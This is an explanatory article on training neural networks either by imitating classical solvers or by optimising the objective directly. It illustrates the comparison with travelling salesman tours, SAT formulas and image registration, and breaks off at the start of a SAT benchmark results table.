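# Imitating a trusted solver versus training directly on its objective

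## Background: solvers, objectives and the three test problems

A solver is a classical, hand-designed algorithm for a problem such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities or lining up two brain scans. Designers can train a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training tunes) to do a solver's job in two ways. In solver imitation, they run the solver on many instances of the problem and train the network, called the student, to reproduce its answers or decisions. In objective training, they train the network on the score of its own answers, without using the solver. This score is the objective, the same quantity the solver is designed to minimize, such as the length of the route.

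Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, gave three reasons not to train a network on a solver's answers. The network's performance is tied to the quality of those answers. Good answers are hard to obtain, and for a new kind of problem it may not be feasible to obtain them. And a user cares more about getting a competitive answer than about replicating another algorithm's. However, Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, points out that imitating a solver is useful when the objective is slow to compute. A finished answer also carries global information, whereas training on the objective can leave a network stuck in a local optimum, an answer that no small change improves. Which approach is better depends on the problem and on how far the solver and the objective can each be trusted.

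### Why replace a solver at all

The usual reason is speed. A delivery firm faces a similar routing problem every morning, and a classical solver starts from scratch each time. A network pays most of its cost once, in training, and afterwards produces an answer in a single pass. Researchers call this amortization, the accountant's word for spreading out a cost. In symbols, if $x$ is an instance, $y$ a candidate answer and $f(y;x)$ the objective, the solver searches for

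$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y;x)$$

afresh for every $x$, while the network learns the whole map from $x$ to $y^\star(x)$ over the instances likely to come up. In one of Amos's examples a trained network needed 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems that took 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. Repeated over millions of steps, that separates a computation of a few hours from one of a month.

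Trained networks are not always faster than the solver. *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (Joshi, Laurent and Bresson, 2019) lists a time of three minutes for Concorde, the standard exact solver for routes, on the paper's hundred-city test problems. The networks took five seconds when they built one route per problem, but an hour and a half when they sampled 1,280 routes per problem and kept the best.

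Bello and colleagues' second motive was that hand-made search rules need revision as soon as the problem statement changes a little, while a network might discover its own rules. This motive favours training directly on the objective, since a really new problem has no solver to copy.

### Some terms from machine learning

In supervised learning, a network trains on inputs paired with the correct outputs, called labels. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs are close to the labels. Solver imitation is supervised learning in which a solver supplies the labels.

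Reinforcement learning needs no labels. The network generates answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. For routes, the reward can be the negative of the length. Objective training often takes this form, but when the score varies smoothly with the network's output, training can follow the slope of the score directly, without trial and error.

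A graph neural network suits inputs made up of things and the links between them. Each node of the graph (a city, for example) has a list of numbers. In every round, each node receives messages from its neighbours and updates its list using a learned rule. After the last round, a small final network computes an answer from the lists. Because all the nodes share one rule, the same network can run on a graph of any size.

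A distribution shift is a difference between the instances a model was trained on and those it is used on. A model may not perform well after such a shift. A shift occurs when a model trained on 20-city problems is given 100 cities, or when a hospital that uses a network for brain scans buys a different scanner.

### The travelling salesman problem

The input is a list of $n$ cities, usually points in the plane. The answer is a tour: an order in which to visit every city once before returning to the start. The objective is the tour's length. With $x_i$ for the position of city $i$ and $\pi(i)$ for the $i$-th city on the tour, it is

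$$L(\pi) = \|x_{\pi(n)} - x_{\pi(1)}\| + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \|x_{\pi(i)} - x_{\pi(i+1)}\|,$$

the sum of the legs plus the leg home. The problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast on every large instance.

Two solvers dominate the literature, and they do different jobs. LKH, by Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University, looks for good tours. It starts with a tour and repeatedly replaces a few of its links with others that make it shorter. *LKH* reports that the solver found optimal tours for every instance with a known optimum that Helsgaun could obtain. However, the method does not prove that a given tour is the shortest.

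Concorde can prove that a tour is a shortest one. It first allows solutions to include fractions of a link, which turns the problem into a linear program, a type of problem that computers handle well. The fractions at each city must add up to two, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. Every real tour satisfies this rule, so the shortest fractional solution is no longer than the shortest tour, and its length is a lower bound. Concorde then raises the bound with the cutting-plane method, which adds rules that all tours satisfy but the current fractional solution breaks. When this stops raising the bound, Concorde uses branch and bound. It splits the tours into two groups, for instance those that use a certain link and those that do not, and works on each group separately. Once the bound reaches the length of a known tour, that tour is provably a shortest one.

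For a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, finding the shortest route took far less time than proving that it was the shortest. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Helsgaun received the table of distances on December 10, 2024 and found a tour of 15,386,177 seconds by the next day. The proof that no tour is shorter was finished in March 2025 and used, by a very rough estimate, 44 years of processor time.

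Solving an 85,900-city problem took over 136 years of processor time, and a proof that long could contain an error. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues therefore stored the proof in a form that a separate program can check, as described in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (2009). Their 6,646-line checker took about 569 hours to confirm that the tour, which LKH had first found, was optimal. Concorde can be trusted because it proves its tours optimal, while trust in LKH rests largely on its record of finding tours that were later proved optimal.

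The largest instances also lack a proof of optimality. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page tracks an instance with 1,904,711 places, for which Yuichi Nagata found the best known tour in October 2025. Nobody has proved that this tour is the shortest, but Concorde's lower bound shows that its optimality gap, the percentage by which it is longer than the shortest tour, is at most 0.0471%.

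### Boolean satisfiability

The input to Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is a logical formula over variables that can each be true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause joins literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The answer is either an assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause or the verdict that none exists. A natural objective is the number of unsatisfied clauses, which is zero exactly when the assignment is a solution. *G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023), a benchmark of graph neural networks, turns a formula into a graph for these networks by making every literal and every clause a node and linking each literal to the clauses that contain it.

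Most modern SAT solvers, including CaDiCaL and Kissat, use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver sets a variable, works out which other assignments that forces, and repeats until it finds a solution or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of assignments responsible, then undoes some of its assignments and continues. Local search instead starts from a complete assignment and flips variables, mostly to reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses. It can find a solution, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

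Each of the four possible assignments to x and y breaks exactly one of the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", so the objective never drops below 1. Listing every assignment would be infeasible with hundreds of variables, but a refutation can avoid this, and here it takes only two steps. If x is false, the first clause forces y to be true and the second clause fails, so x must be true. If x is true, the third clause forces y to be true and the fourth fails. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) uses this example to explain LRAT, a proof format in which each step lists, in order, the earlier clauses it relies on. A checker for these proofs doesn't need to search, and can be small enough for people to verify the checker too.

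Users can therefore check a satisfiability solver's answer without trusting its reasoning, either by substituting the assignment into the formula or by running the checker on the refutation. The 2026 rules of the SAT Competition, the field's regular contest, require every solver in the main track to supply certificates for both kinds of answer (*Competition Tracks*). *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) explains that under that year's rules, an instance counted as unsolved if the proof checker ran out of time, and a solver faced disqualification if it produced a wrong assignment or called a formula unsatisfiable when a solution was known. *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports no wrong certificates that year, although checkers timed out on some proofs.

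This assurance is limited because a certificate covers only the steps that the checker derives. The proofs in *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), for example, contain "trusted additions", which are clauses added to the proof even though they need not follow from the earlier ones. Proof checking can also worsen a solver's performance. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, or KIT (2026), entered its parallel solver Mallob in the 2026 competition with and without real-time proof checking, and the version with checking did significantly worse. That version also used CaDiCaL instead of Kissat, so checking may not account for the whole difference.

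### Deformable image registration

The input is a pair of images, often three-dimensional medical scans: a fixed image $I_f$ and a moving image $I_m$. The answer is a deformation $\varphi$, which assigns a displacement to every point so that the warped moving image lines up with the fixed one. Researchers use registration to compare a patient's brain with a standard template, and radiotherapists use it to follow organs as they move. Jena, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning in Medical Image Registration*, write the objective, for one pair, as

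$$\mathcal{L}(I_f,\, I_m \circ \varphi) + \mathcal{R}(\varphi).$$

The first term measures how much the two images differ, for example by the mean squared difference in brightness. The second penalises undesirable deformations, such as jagged ones. ANTs, the best-known solver, and similar tools like NiftyReg and Demons minimise this kind of objective from scratch for each pair of images, in many small steps.

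These tools come with no proof or certificate of optimality. The objective is non-convex, so a search can settle in a local optimum, and there is no lower bound for measuring how far the result is from the best. ANTs does have a record of use. Jena and colleagues list applications to brain, lung and heart images and to atlases of the developing mouse brain, with virtually no change in the algorithm. They also note that slowness, an old complaint about such tools, is now much less of a problem, because versions for graphics processors run orders of magnitude faster without losing accuracy.

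The objective is the weaker point, because a neurologist who registers two brains wants hippocampus to land on hippocampus, while the objective only rewards matching bright points with bright points and dark with dark. Jena and colleagues tested how closely the two are related by using ANTs to register all pairs of scans within each of four brain datasets. They computed the Dice score, which measures the overlap of anatomical regions from 0 to 1, and compared it with the mutual information between brightness and region, which measures how much a pixel's brightness reveals about its region. The correlation was 0.89. The datasets also differ in scanner, resolution and labelling protocol, so the correlation is not clean evidence of cause. But the argument holds without it, because matching brightness cannot distinguish regions that share the same brightness.

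Some registration networks also train on outlines of anatomical regions. Papers often call this "supervised" or "weakly supervised" learning, but "label-map supervision" is less likely to mislead because this training doesn't involve copying a solver.

### Exact scores and proxies

Image similarity is a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what people want but may not always match it. Tour length and the number of unsatisfied clauses are exact objectives. A shorter tour is a better tour, and an assignment with no unsatisfied clauses is a solution, regardless of how the network found it.

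An exact result is exact only for the problem as stated. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives a tour that is optimal to the second, but its walking times are estimates from routing software, so another route might well be faster for a real walker. A count of zero unsatisfied clauses proves that a solution exists, but a higher count doesn't show whether one exists. An assignment that satisfies 999 clauses out of 1,000 may still be useless, since the true solutions can look nothing like it, or there may be none.

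Training on an objective optimises the score directly, so any mismatch between the score and the intended purpose immediately affects the model. Imitating a solver does not remove this mismatch. ANTs also minimises image dissimilarity, so a student that copies its deformations is still learning from solutions to a proxy objective.

### Early history

The first well-known neural approach to the travelling salesman problem used the objective directly. In 1985 John Hopfield and David Tank built tour length into the energy function of a network, with penalties for breaking the problem's constraints. According to Bello and colleagues, this line of work did poorly in careful benchmarks, and researchers largely neglected it after about 2000. Interest returned with *Pointer Networks* (2015), in which Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly trained a network to build a tour by pointing at one input city after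 another. It learned from solvers' tours, which were exact for up to 20 cities and approximate for 50, where exact tours required too much computation. A year later Bello and colleagues trained the same kind of network by reinforcement learning on tour length. Registration also moved from imitation to the objective. The earliest networks learned from deformations that people or classical solvers had produced, and VoxelMorph was among the first to train without them. A recent comparison, *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026), trains versions of a pointer network on optimal tours, on tours that people made, and by reinforcement learning on length.

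## The two training signals, step by step

Solver imitation and objective training can use the same network. They differ in the loss, the number that training tries to lower. Write $\hat y_\theta(x)$ for the answer that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives on instance $x$, and $y^\star(x)$ for the solver's answer. When answers are lists of numbers, the simplest imitation loss is the squared distance between the two:

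$$\ell_{\text{reg}}(x) = \|\hat y_\theta(x) - y^\star(x)\|^2.$$

Objective training puts the network's answer into the objective instead:

$$\ell_{\text{obj}}(x) = f(\hat y_\theta(x);\, x).$$

In both cases, training lowers the average loss over many instances. Amos calls the imitation loss regression-based and the other objective-based, and Sambharya and Stellato (2024) make the same distinction in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*. In robotics and control, the imitation approach is usually called behavioural cloning.

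If $f$ is smooth, the chain rule gives the slope of the second loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{obj}}(x) = \left(\frac{\partial \hat y_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_y f(\hat y_\theta(x);\, x).$$

The last factor is the direction in which a small change to the answer would raise the objective fastest. The first factor converts this into a change in the parameters, and training steps in the opposite direction. An ordinary gradient-based solver follows the same slope, but it updates a single answer, whereas training updates parameters shared by all instances. Amos therefore hypothesizes that objective training works best where a gradient-based solver would also succeed from scratch. There may be exceptions, because a network can use what it has learned on other instances.

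The regression loss depends only on distance from the solver's answer, so two equally distant answers have the same loss even if one is nearly as good as the solver's and the other is terrible. Designers could correct for this by giving more weight to the components of the answer that matter most to the objective, but Amos notes that they often don't. The table below rearranges his list of advantages and drawbacks.

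| | Regression loss | Objective loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's answers | Training needs one per instance, which may be expensive | Training needs none |
| Objective | Training need not compute it, but usually cannot use it either | Training computes it for every answer |
| Slope of the objective | Not necessary | Often necessary |
| Information | Global, through the solver's answer | Local, so training can get stuck in a local optimum |
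| Several best answers | May be hard to learn | Easy to learn |

Training can also use the sum of the two losses. Amos expects this to work especially well when only a few instances have solver answers.

Amos cites an experimental comparison by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2022), *Teaching Networks to Solve Optimization Problems*, which trained the same networks with and without a solver on four problems. Three were standard data analysis tasks: fitting curves, finding the main directions of variation in a set of images, and summarising a cloud of points by a few well-placed ones. The fourth was to divide electricity demand among the generators of a 2,000-node test grid at the lowest cost. The two kinds of training gave similar results on the first three problems, but the gap was larger on the power grid, where imitation did better.

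The likely reason is the grid problem's constraints. Supply must equal demand, and each generator has a minimum and maximum output. The solver's answers already satisfy these rules, while the objective-trained network had to learn them from penalty terms added to the cost. Tuning the penalties more carefully narrowed the gap. The evaluation also favoured imitation because Liu and colleagues measured optimality by distance from the solver's outputs, which is nearly what imitation minimises, rather than by the cost of the electricity. A plan could differ substantially from the solver's and still cost little more. The data were also limited to one week of hourly demand, with the odd hours used for training and the even hours for testing.

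### Tours

Neither formula applies directly to the travelling salesman problem, because a tour cannot change by a small amount. Most networks for this problem therefore produce probabilities. A network that builds a tour city by city gives each unvisited city a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole tour $\pi$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$p_\theta(\pi \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta\big(\pi(t) \mid \pi(1), \ldots, \pi(t-1),\, x\big).$$

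Such a rule for choosing the next step is known as a policy. To imitate a solver's tour $\pi^\star$, training minimises the cross-entropy

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(\pi^\star(t) \mid \pi^\star(1), \ldots, \pi^\star(t-1),\, x\big).$$

Each term is zero if the network is certain of the solver's next city, and grows without limit as that city's probability approaches zero. The network always predicts the next city from the solver's partial tour, which is called teacher forcing. Even if it would have chosen a different city at step 3, it receives the solver's first three cities at step 4. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the whole loss equals $-\log p_\theta(\pi^\star \mid x)$, so training by imitation makes the solver's tour more probable.

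Objective training minimises the expected length of the network's own tours,

$$J(\theta \mid x) = \sum_\pi p_\theta(\pi \mid x)\, L(\pi).$$

The length of a given tour does not depend on the parameters, but its probability does. The slope is therefore $\sum_\pi L(\pi)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\pi \mid x)$. There are far too many tours to add up, but since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, this sum is also an average over tours drawn from the policy, and a computer can estimate an average by sampling. The resulting method is REINFORCE, which Bello and colleagues applied to tours in the form

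$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p_\theta}\Big[\big(L(\pi) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\pi \mid x)\Big].$$

The baseline $b(x)$ is an estimate of how long the network's tours on this instance usually are. Subtracting it does not change the average gradient estimate, because the probabilities always sum to one and so $\sum_\pi b(x)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\pi \mid x) = 0$, but it makes the estimate much less noisy. Without a baseline, every sampled tour would become less likely, since all lengths are positive, and progress would depend on long tours losing more probability than short ones. With a baseline, tours shorter than usual become more likely and longer ones become less likely.

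In each training step, Bello and colleagues' program draws a batch of instances, samples one tour for each, measures the lengths, subtracts the baselines and updates the parameters. The simplest baseline is a running average of recent lengths. All instances share this average, so if the cities of one instance are widely scattered, even its best tour may be longer than the baseline, and training would discourage it. Bello and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the critic, to predict the expected length for each instance. A newer option is to keep a copy of the policy and use the lengths of the copy's tours as the baseline. *Geometric Self-Supervised Pre-training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) replaces its baseline model with the current one whenever a statistical test confirms that the current one's tours are shorter on average.

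Both updates move the parameters along the gradient of a tour's log-probability, multiplied by a weight. Imitation uses the solver's tour $\pi^\star$, so it follows $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\pi^\star \mid x)$ with a fixed weight of 1. REINFORCE uses a tour $\pi$ that the network has produced, and follows $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\pi \mid x)$ with weight $b(x) - L(\pi)$, which varies in size and sign.

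### A worked example with four cities

Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a rectangle 10 units wide and 1 unit high. Ignoring the starting city and the direction of travel, there are three possible tours. The tour around the edge has length 22. Each diagonal is $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ units long, so the tour that uses the diagonals and the two short sides has length 22.10, and the tour that uses the diagonals and the two long sides has length 40.10. We can compare two policies that both give the best tour a probability of 0.8.

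| | Length 22 | Length 22.10 | Length 40.10 | Imitation loss | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.223 | 22.02 |
| Policy 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 25.62 |

Both policies have an imitation loss of $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.223$, since the loss depends only on the probability each policy gives the solver's tour. But the first policy's tours are on average 0.1% longer than the best tour, while the second policy's are more than 16% longer.

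The updates differ just as much. If the baseline equals the expected length, REINFORCE gives the 40.10 tour a weight of −14.48 under the second policy, but gives the 22.10 tour a weight of only −0.08 under the first. It therefore corrects the larger mistake about 180 times as strongly, whereas imitation corrects both equally. REINFORCE's weighting suits a delivery firm that pays by the kilometre. It is a drawback for someone who needs exactly the shortest tour, because objective training provides very little signal for telling 22 from 22.10, and sampling noise may drown it out in practice.

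The two methods also train the network on different situations, as the same rectangle shows. Its corners are A, B, C and D in order around the edge, with AB and CD as the long sides. If the solver's tour is A, D, C, B, the network trained with teacher forcing practises choosing a city after A, then after A and D, and then after A, D and C. It never practises choosing one after A and C, where it would be if it began with a diagonal. Going to B from there leads to a tour of 22.10 and going to D leads to one of 40.10, but the imitation loss doesn't cover this choice. In objective training, some sampled tours will begin with the diagonal, and the network will learn from their lengths to continue to B.

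A student trains on the solver's states, but in use it has to continue from states it reaches itself, where one mistake can lead to others. A network trained on the objective learns from its own states from the start. In principle, a designer could combine the two approaches by running the solver from every state the student reaches to find the best continuation, but this would require many more solver runs.

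### Satisfiability

For satisfiability, a typical graph neural network gives every variable $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being true, all at once. If a solver has found a satisfying assignment with values $a_i$ (1 for true and 0 for false), imitation again uses cross-entropy, now one variable at a time:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_i \big[a_i \log p_i + (1 - a_i) \log(1 - p_i)\big].$$

The number of unsatisfied clauses moves in whole steps and so has no useful slope. Objective training therefore needs a relaxation, a continuous version of the discrete problem. For a clause $c$, let $c^+$ be the variables that occur in it plainly and $c^-$ those that occur negated. One of the losses in the benchmark by Li and colleagues is

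$$V_c = 1 - \prod_{i \in c^+} (1 - p_i) \prod_{i \in c^-} p_i, \qquad \ell_{\text{clause}} = -\sum_c \log V_c.$$

$V_c$ is the probability that clause $c$ is true if each variable is set independently with these probabilities. For example, if x has a probability of 0.9 and y has a probability of 0.8, the clause "x or not y" fails only when x is false and y is true. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so $V_c$ is 0.92 and the clause adds 0.083 to the loss. Computing this loss requires no solver. Any satisfying assignment brings it to zero, whereas the cross-entropy reaches zero only at the one assignment the solver happened to return.

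The relaxation and the count of unsatisfied clauses have the same solutions, but they can rank failed answers differently. Suppose a formula has 1,000 clauses, each with three different variables. If the network gives every variable a probability of one half, each $V_c$ is 7/8 and the loss is about 134. A definite assignment that satisfies 999 clauses and breaks one has an infinite loss.

Li and colleagues also tested a loss that replaces "and" and "or" with smooth versions of the minimum and the maximum. With some networks, training with this loss became unstable and failed to converge. They describe the clause loss as stable on all datasets, but their results include failed runs with it for one network on one dataset.

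The clause loss directly trains a network only to find assignments. A solver can also supply labels for other tasks, such as predicting whether a formula has a solution. If the formula has none, the solver can label the variables in an unsatisfiable core, a minimal set of clauses that cannot all be satisfied together.

### Registration

Registration is the simplest of the three cases, because a deformation is a list of numbers and the general formulas apply almost unchanged. If $\hat\varphi$ is the network's deformation and $\varphi^\star$ is the one that ANTs or another solver has computed, the imitation loss is the squared distance between them, summed over all points $u$ of the image:

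$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = \sum_u \|\hat\varphi(u) - \varphi^\star(u)\|^2.$$

Objective training uses the solver's own kind of objective, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second term:

$$\ell_{\text{obj}} = \mathcal{L}(I_f,\, I_m \circ \hat\varphi) + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(\hat\varphi).$$

The first term measures image dissimilarity and the second measures roughness, for example by how much the displacement changes from each point to the next. The program interpolates brightness between neighbouring points, so the warped image varies smoothly with the displacements, and training can use the chain rule without sampling or a baseline.

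The value of $\lambda$ sets the balance. If it is too small, the network can match brightness with a jagged, anatomically implausible deformation. If it is too large, the deformation is too stiff to line up the details. In imitation, $\lambda$ does not appear in the student's training loss, but the student learns deformations that reflect the value chosen for the solver. Changing that value requires running the solver again on all the training pairs and then retraining the student. A network trained directly on the objective also needs retraining, but no new labels.

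Inside an organ of uniform brightness, small displacements leave the warped image almost unchanged, so the first term of the objective provides no guidance and only the roughness term determines the displacements there. The imitation loss still penalizes every difference from the solver's displacements, even though the solver had no more information about that region and also relied on its roughness term. As with the two policies on the rectangle, imitation errors of the same size can change the objective a lot or hardly at all.

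Here the network produces its answer from the two images in one pass. It makes no earlier choices that could be wrong, so there is no need to decide whether to train it on the solver's states or its own. The same is true of satisfiability networks that predict all the variables together.

### What each signal needs

Imitation needs a solver that works on the problem and enough time to run it once for each training instance. According to *An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2019), this restricts training to small instances, because solving a large set of big ones is intractable. The same paper notes that reinforcement learning needs more computation and more samples than imitation. Early in reinforcement learning, the network's tours are close to random, so it has to learn by comparing bad tours with worse ones, while a network trained by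 imitation learns from good tours from the first step.

*Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) shows how the training data differ. For imitation, Concorde solved 1.28 million instances of 20 to 50 cities, and the network trained on this set ten times. For reinforcement learning, the network trained on 128,000 new random instances in each of 100 rounds. Both networks thus trained on 12.8 million examples, but the reinforcement learning network almost never trained on the same instance twice, because generating a new instance without a label takes almost no computation.

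Imitation also depends on the quality of the labels. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) states that a student is unlikely to surpass the solver it imitates. This hardly matters for tours from Concorde, because no shorter tours exist. It does matter when the solver is only approximate, as it must be on very large instances.

Approximate labels are not always harmful, however. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim et al., 2024) studies networks that predict how much each input feature contributed to another model's output, a quantity that takes exponential time to compute exactly. It proves that, with a squared loss, random label errors that average to zero for each instance only slow training down. Systematic errors remain because, in the limit, the network learns the average label, including its bias. If the result carries over to registration, a solver whose deformations scatter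 randomly around the right one would be a usable teacher, but a solver that always stops a little short would produce a student that does the same. This reasoning holds only if the average of the possible labels is itself a good answer, which it isn't when a problem has several quite different solutions.

Objective training needs a score that a computer can evaluate millions of times. Tour length works well because it takes only $n$ distances and a sum. It is also quick enough to compute that it can be used after training. Bello and colleagues' "active search" continues to update the network on the one instance a user wants solved, and keeps the shortest tour found. Imitation has no equivalent, because it would require the solver's answer to that instance, which would make the network unnecessary.

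When the real objective is slow to compute, designers may have to train on a substitute. In the point-cloud problem, Liu and colleagues judged their networks by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud must move to form another. This distance was too slow to compute during training, so the networks trained without a solver used a faster approximation. The networks trained by imitation used labels from a solver for the original problem.

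Both signals remain in use. According to *Learning to Solve Compositional Geometry Routing Problems* (2026), one large family of routing networks descends from reinforcement learning on tour length. Another family typically trains on labels and puts most of its computation into choosing each next city.

### Answers, decisions and traces

A student can copy any of three things from a solver. The first is the final answer, which may be a tour, an assignment or a deformation. The second is a single decision the solver makes while it runs, such as which variable a satisfiability solver sets next, or which link Concorde uses to split the tours into two groups. The third is the full trace, meaning every intermediate state from start to finish. For ANTs, this would be the whole series of gradually improving deformations.

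Next-city training on Concorde's tours teaches a network to copy answers rather than decisions, because Concorde never chooses a next city. The researchers cut its finished tour into $n$ steps. Joshi and colleagues also trained networks to predict the answer more directly, by judging for each link separately whether it belongs to the tour. Both kinds of network learn from the same tours, and neither receives any information about how Concorde found them.

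Copying a trace requires a network that works in steps itself, with intermediate answers $\hat y^0, \hat y^1, \ldots, \hat y^K$. Amos describes a loss for such networks that takes every step into account:

$$\ell_\Sigma = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k\, \ell(\hat y^k).$$

The weights $w_k$ set how much the early steps matter. This is still not trace imitation, because $\ell$ compares each intermediate answer with the solver's final answer or puts it into the objective. The network is free to get there by its own route. To copy the route, the loss would have to compare each step with the solver's step of the same number:

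$$\ell_{\text{trace}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \|\hat y^k - y^k\|^2,$$

where $y^k$ is the solver's $k$-th intermediate answer.

Long traces are hard to train through in practice because a program has to store every step and pass the slope back through each one. Amos reports that most methods stop at tens of steps, while solving a problem from scratch may take hundreds of thousands. A form of teacher forcing avoids this by starting each step from the solver's previous state, so every step becomes a separate training example. The network then trains only on states that the solver visited, as it does with tours.

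A student that copies a solver's answers may reach them by a different method. Li and colleagues examined a network trained only on whether formulas are satisfiable, and read off an assignment from its internal state after each round of message passing. At first, many variables changed value between rounds and the number of unsatisfied clauses fell. Then the network stabilized. This resembles greedy local search. They found no sign that such networks learn to perform conflict-driven clause learning. Networks trained on ordinary formulas did badly on formulas with a solver's learned clauses added, even though a backtracking solver finishes those formulas in a few steps.

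## When a problem has many correct answers

The cross-entropy loss counts only the solver's assignment as correct, so a student that finds a different satisfying assignment has a high loss, and training moves it away from a correct answer. A problem can have many correct answers that differ widely. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) notes that a Sudoku puzzle with 16 digits filled in can have as many as 10,000 solutions, and that two of them may differ in 61 of the 81 squares.

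### A formula with two solutions

The formula $(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y)$ requires exactly one of x and y to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its solutions are (1,0) and (0,1). Let $p$ and $q$ be the network's probabilities that x and y are true, and suppose that each solution appears as the label half the time. The average imitation loss is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log q + \log(1-q)\big].$$

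The average loss is lowest at $p = q = 0.5$, where it equals 1.386. Rounding both probabilities up gives (1,1) and rounding both down gives (0,0), and each breaks a clause. The output (0.9, 0.1) rounds to a solution but has a higher average loss, 2.408, because its loss is 4.605 whenever the label is (0,1).

The clause loss for the same formula is

$$-\log\big(1 - (1-p)(1-q)\big) - \log(1 - pq).$$

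At (0.5, 0.5) each clause is true with probability 3/4, so the loss is $-2\log 0.75 \approx 0.575$. This point is a saddle, where the slope is zero but the loss can still fall. If $p$ rises by a small amount $t$ and $q$ falls by $t$, or the reverse, the loss falls to $-2\log(0.75 + t^2)$. The loss rises only if both probabilities move in the same direction. Training can therefore move from any small imbalance between x and y towards one of the solutions, and at (0.9, 0.1) the loss is 0.189.

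A graph neural network may lack that small imbalance. In this formula's graph, x and y have exactly the same kinds of links. If their nodes start with the same list of numbers, they receive the same messages in every round, so $p$ equals $q$ whatever the network's parameters. Its best possible output is then (0.5, 0.5), even with the clause loss. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) give each node random starting numbers, so $p$ and $q$ can differ. Perfect symmetry probably matters little in larger formulas. When Li and colleagues switched from shared to random starting numbers in their benchmark, the share of formulas solved changed by less than one percentage point.

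If the solver always returns (1,0), the labels no longer conflict, and the imitation loss can fall to zero. The student then learns the problem and also the solver's tie-breaking rule, which might be to try "true" first for the lowest-numbered variable. A network that reads the variables in order can learn this rule, but a graph neural network usually isn't given the numbering. It then can't predict how the solver will break ties, even though the solver is consistent, so its best prediction is again (0.5, 0.5).

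The trouble also depends on the network predicting all the variables at once. A network that predicts one value at a time can give x a probability of 0.5, then predict y based on the value picked for x. Trained on evenly split labels, it would return a correct answer every time. It would be slower, because it has to run once per variable.

### Sudoku puzzles with several solutions

Nandwani and colleagues measured the effect on Sudoku with a graph neural network that fills in all the squares together. Half of their 20,000 training puzzles had several solutions, with an average of almost 14. They tested the network on new puzzles and accepted any valid completion.

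Nandwani and colleagues tested several ways to train a network when some puzzles are ambiguous, meaning they have more than one solution. When they gave each ambiguous training puzzle one arbitrary solution as its fixed label, the network solved 13.65% of the ambiguous test puzzles. When they used up to five solutions per puzzle, each as a separate label, it solved 9.13%. Removing all the ambiguous training puzzles raised the figure to 66.39%, although this left only half the data. All three networks scored between 87% and 90% on test puzzles with a single solution, so training on ambiguous puzzles hurt performance almost entirely on ambiguous puzzles. The researchers also observe that a classical solver tends to find a problem easier when it has many solutions, whereas their networks did worse as the number of solutions grew.

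### Imitation and the clause loss on seven kinds of formula

None of these Sudoku networks trained on an objective. Li and colleagues' benchmark does compare solver imitation with objective training, on seven datasets of artificial formulas:

- SR formulas come from a generator that adds random clauses until the formula has no solution, and then flips one literal in the last clause so that it has one again.
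- 3-SAT formulas have three random literals per clause, and about half of them are satisfiable.
- Community Attachment and Popularity-Similarity formulas imitate industrial ones. In the former, variables form groups that mostly share clauses. In the latter, some variables occur far more often than others.
- The remaining three datasets translate questions about graphs into logic, for example whether a graph contains $k$ nodes that are all linked to each other (a $k$-clique).

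Formulas in the first four datasets have 10 to 40 variables at the easy level and 40 to 200 at the medium level. For imitation, CaDiCaL supplied one satisfying assignment per formula. For objective training, Li and colleagues used the clause loss and the loss based on smooth versions of "and" and "or". They tuned the settings for each network and repeated each run with three random seeds. They counted a test formula as solved only if the predicted assignment satisfied every clause. The table gives the percentage of satisfiable test formulas solved by NeuroSAT, a well-known graph neural network for this problem.

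| Dataset | Easy: imitation | Easy: clause loss | Medium: imitation | Medium: clause loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 88.47 | 79.79 | 34.97 | 37.25 |
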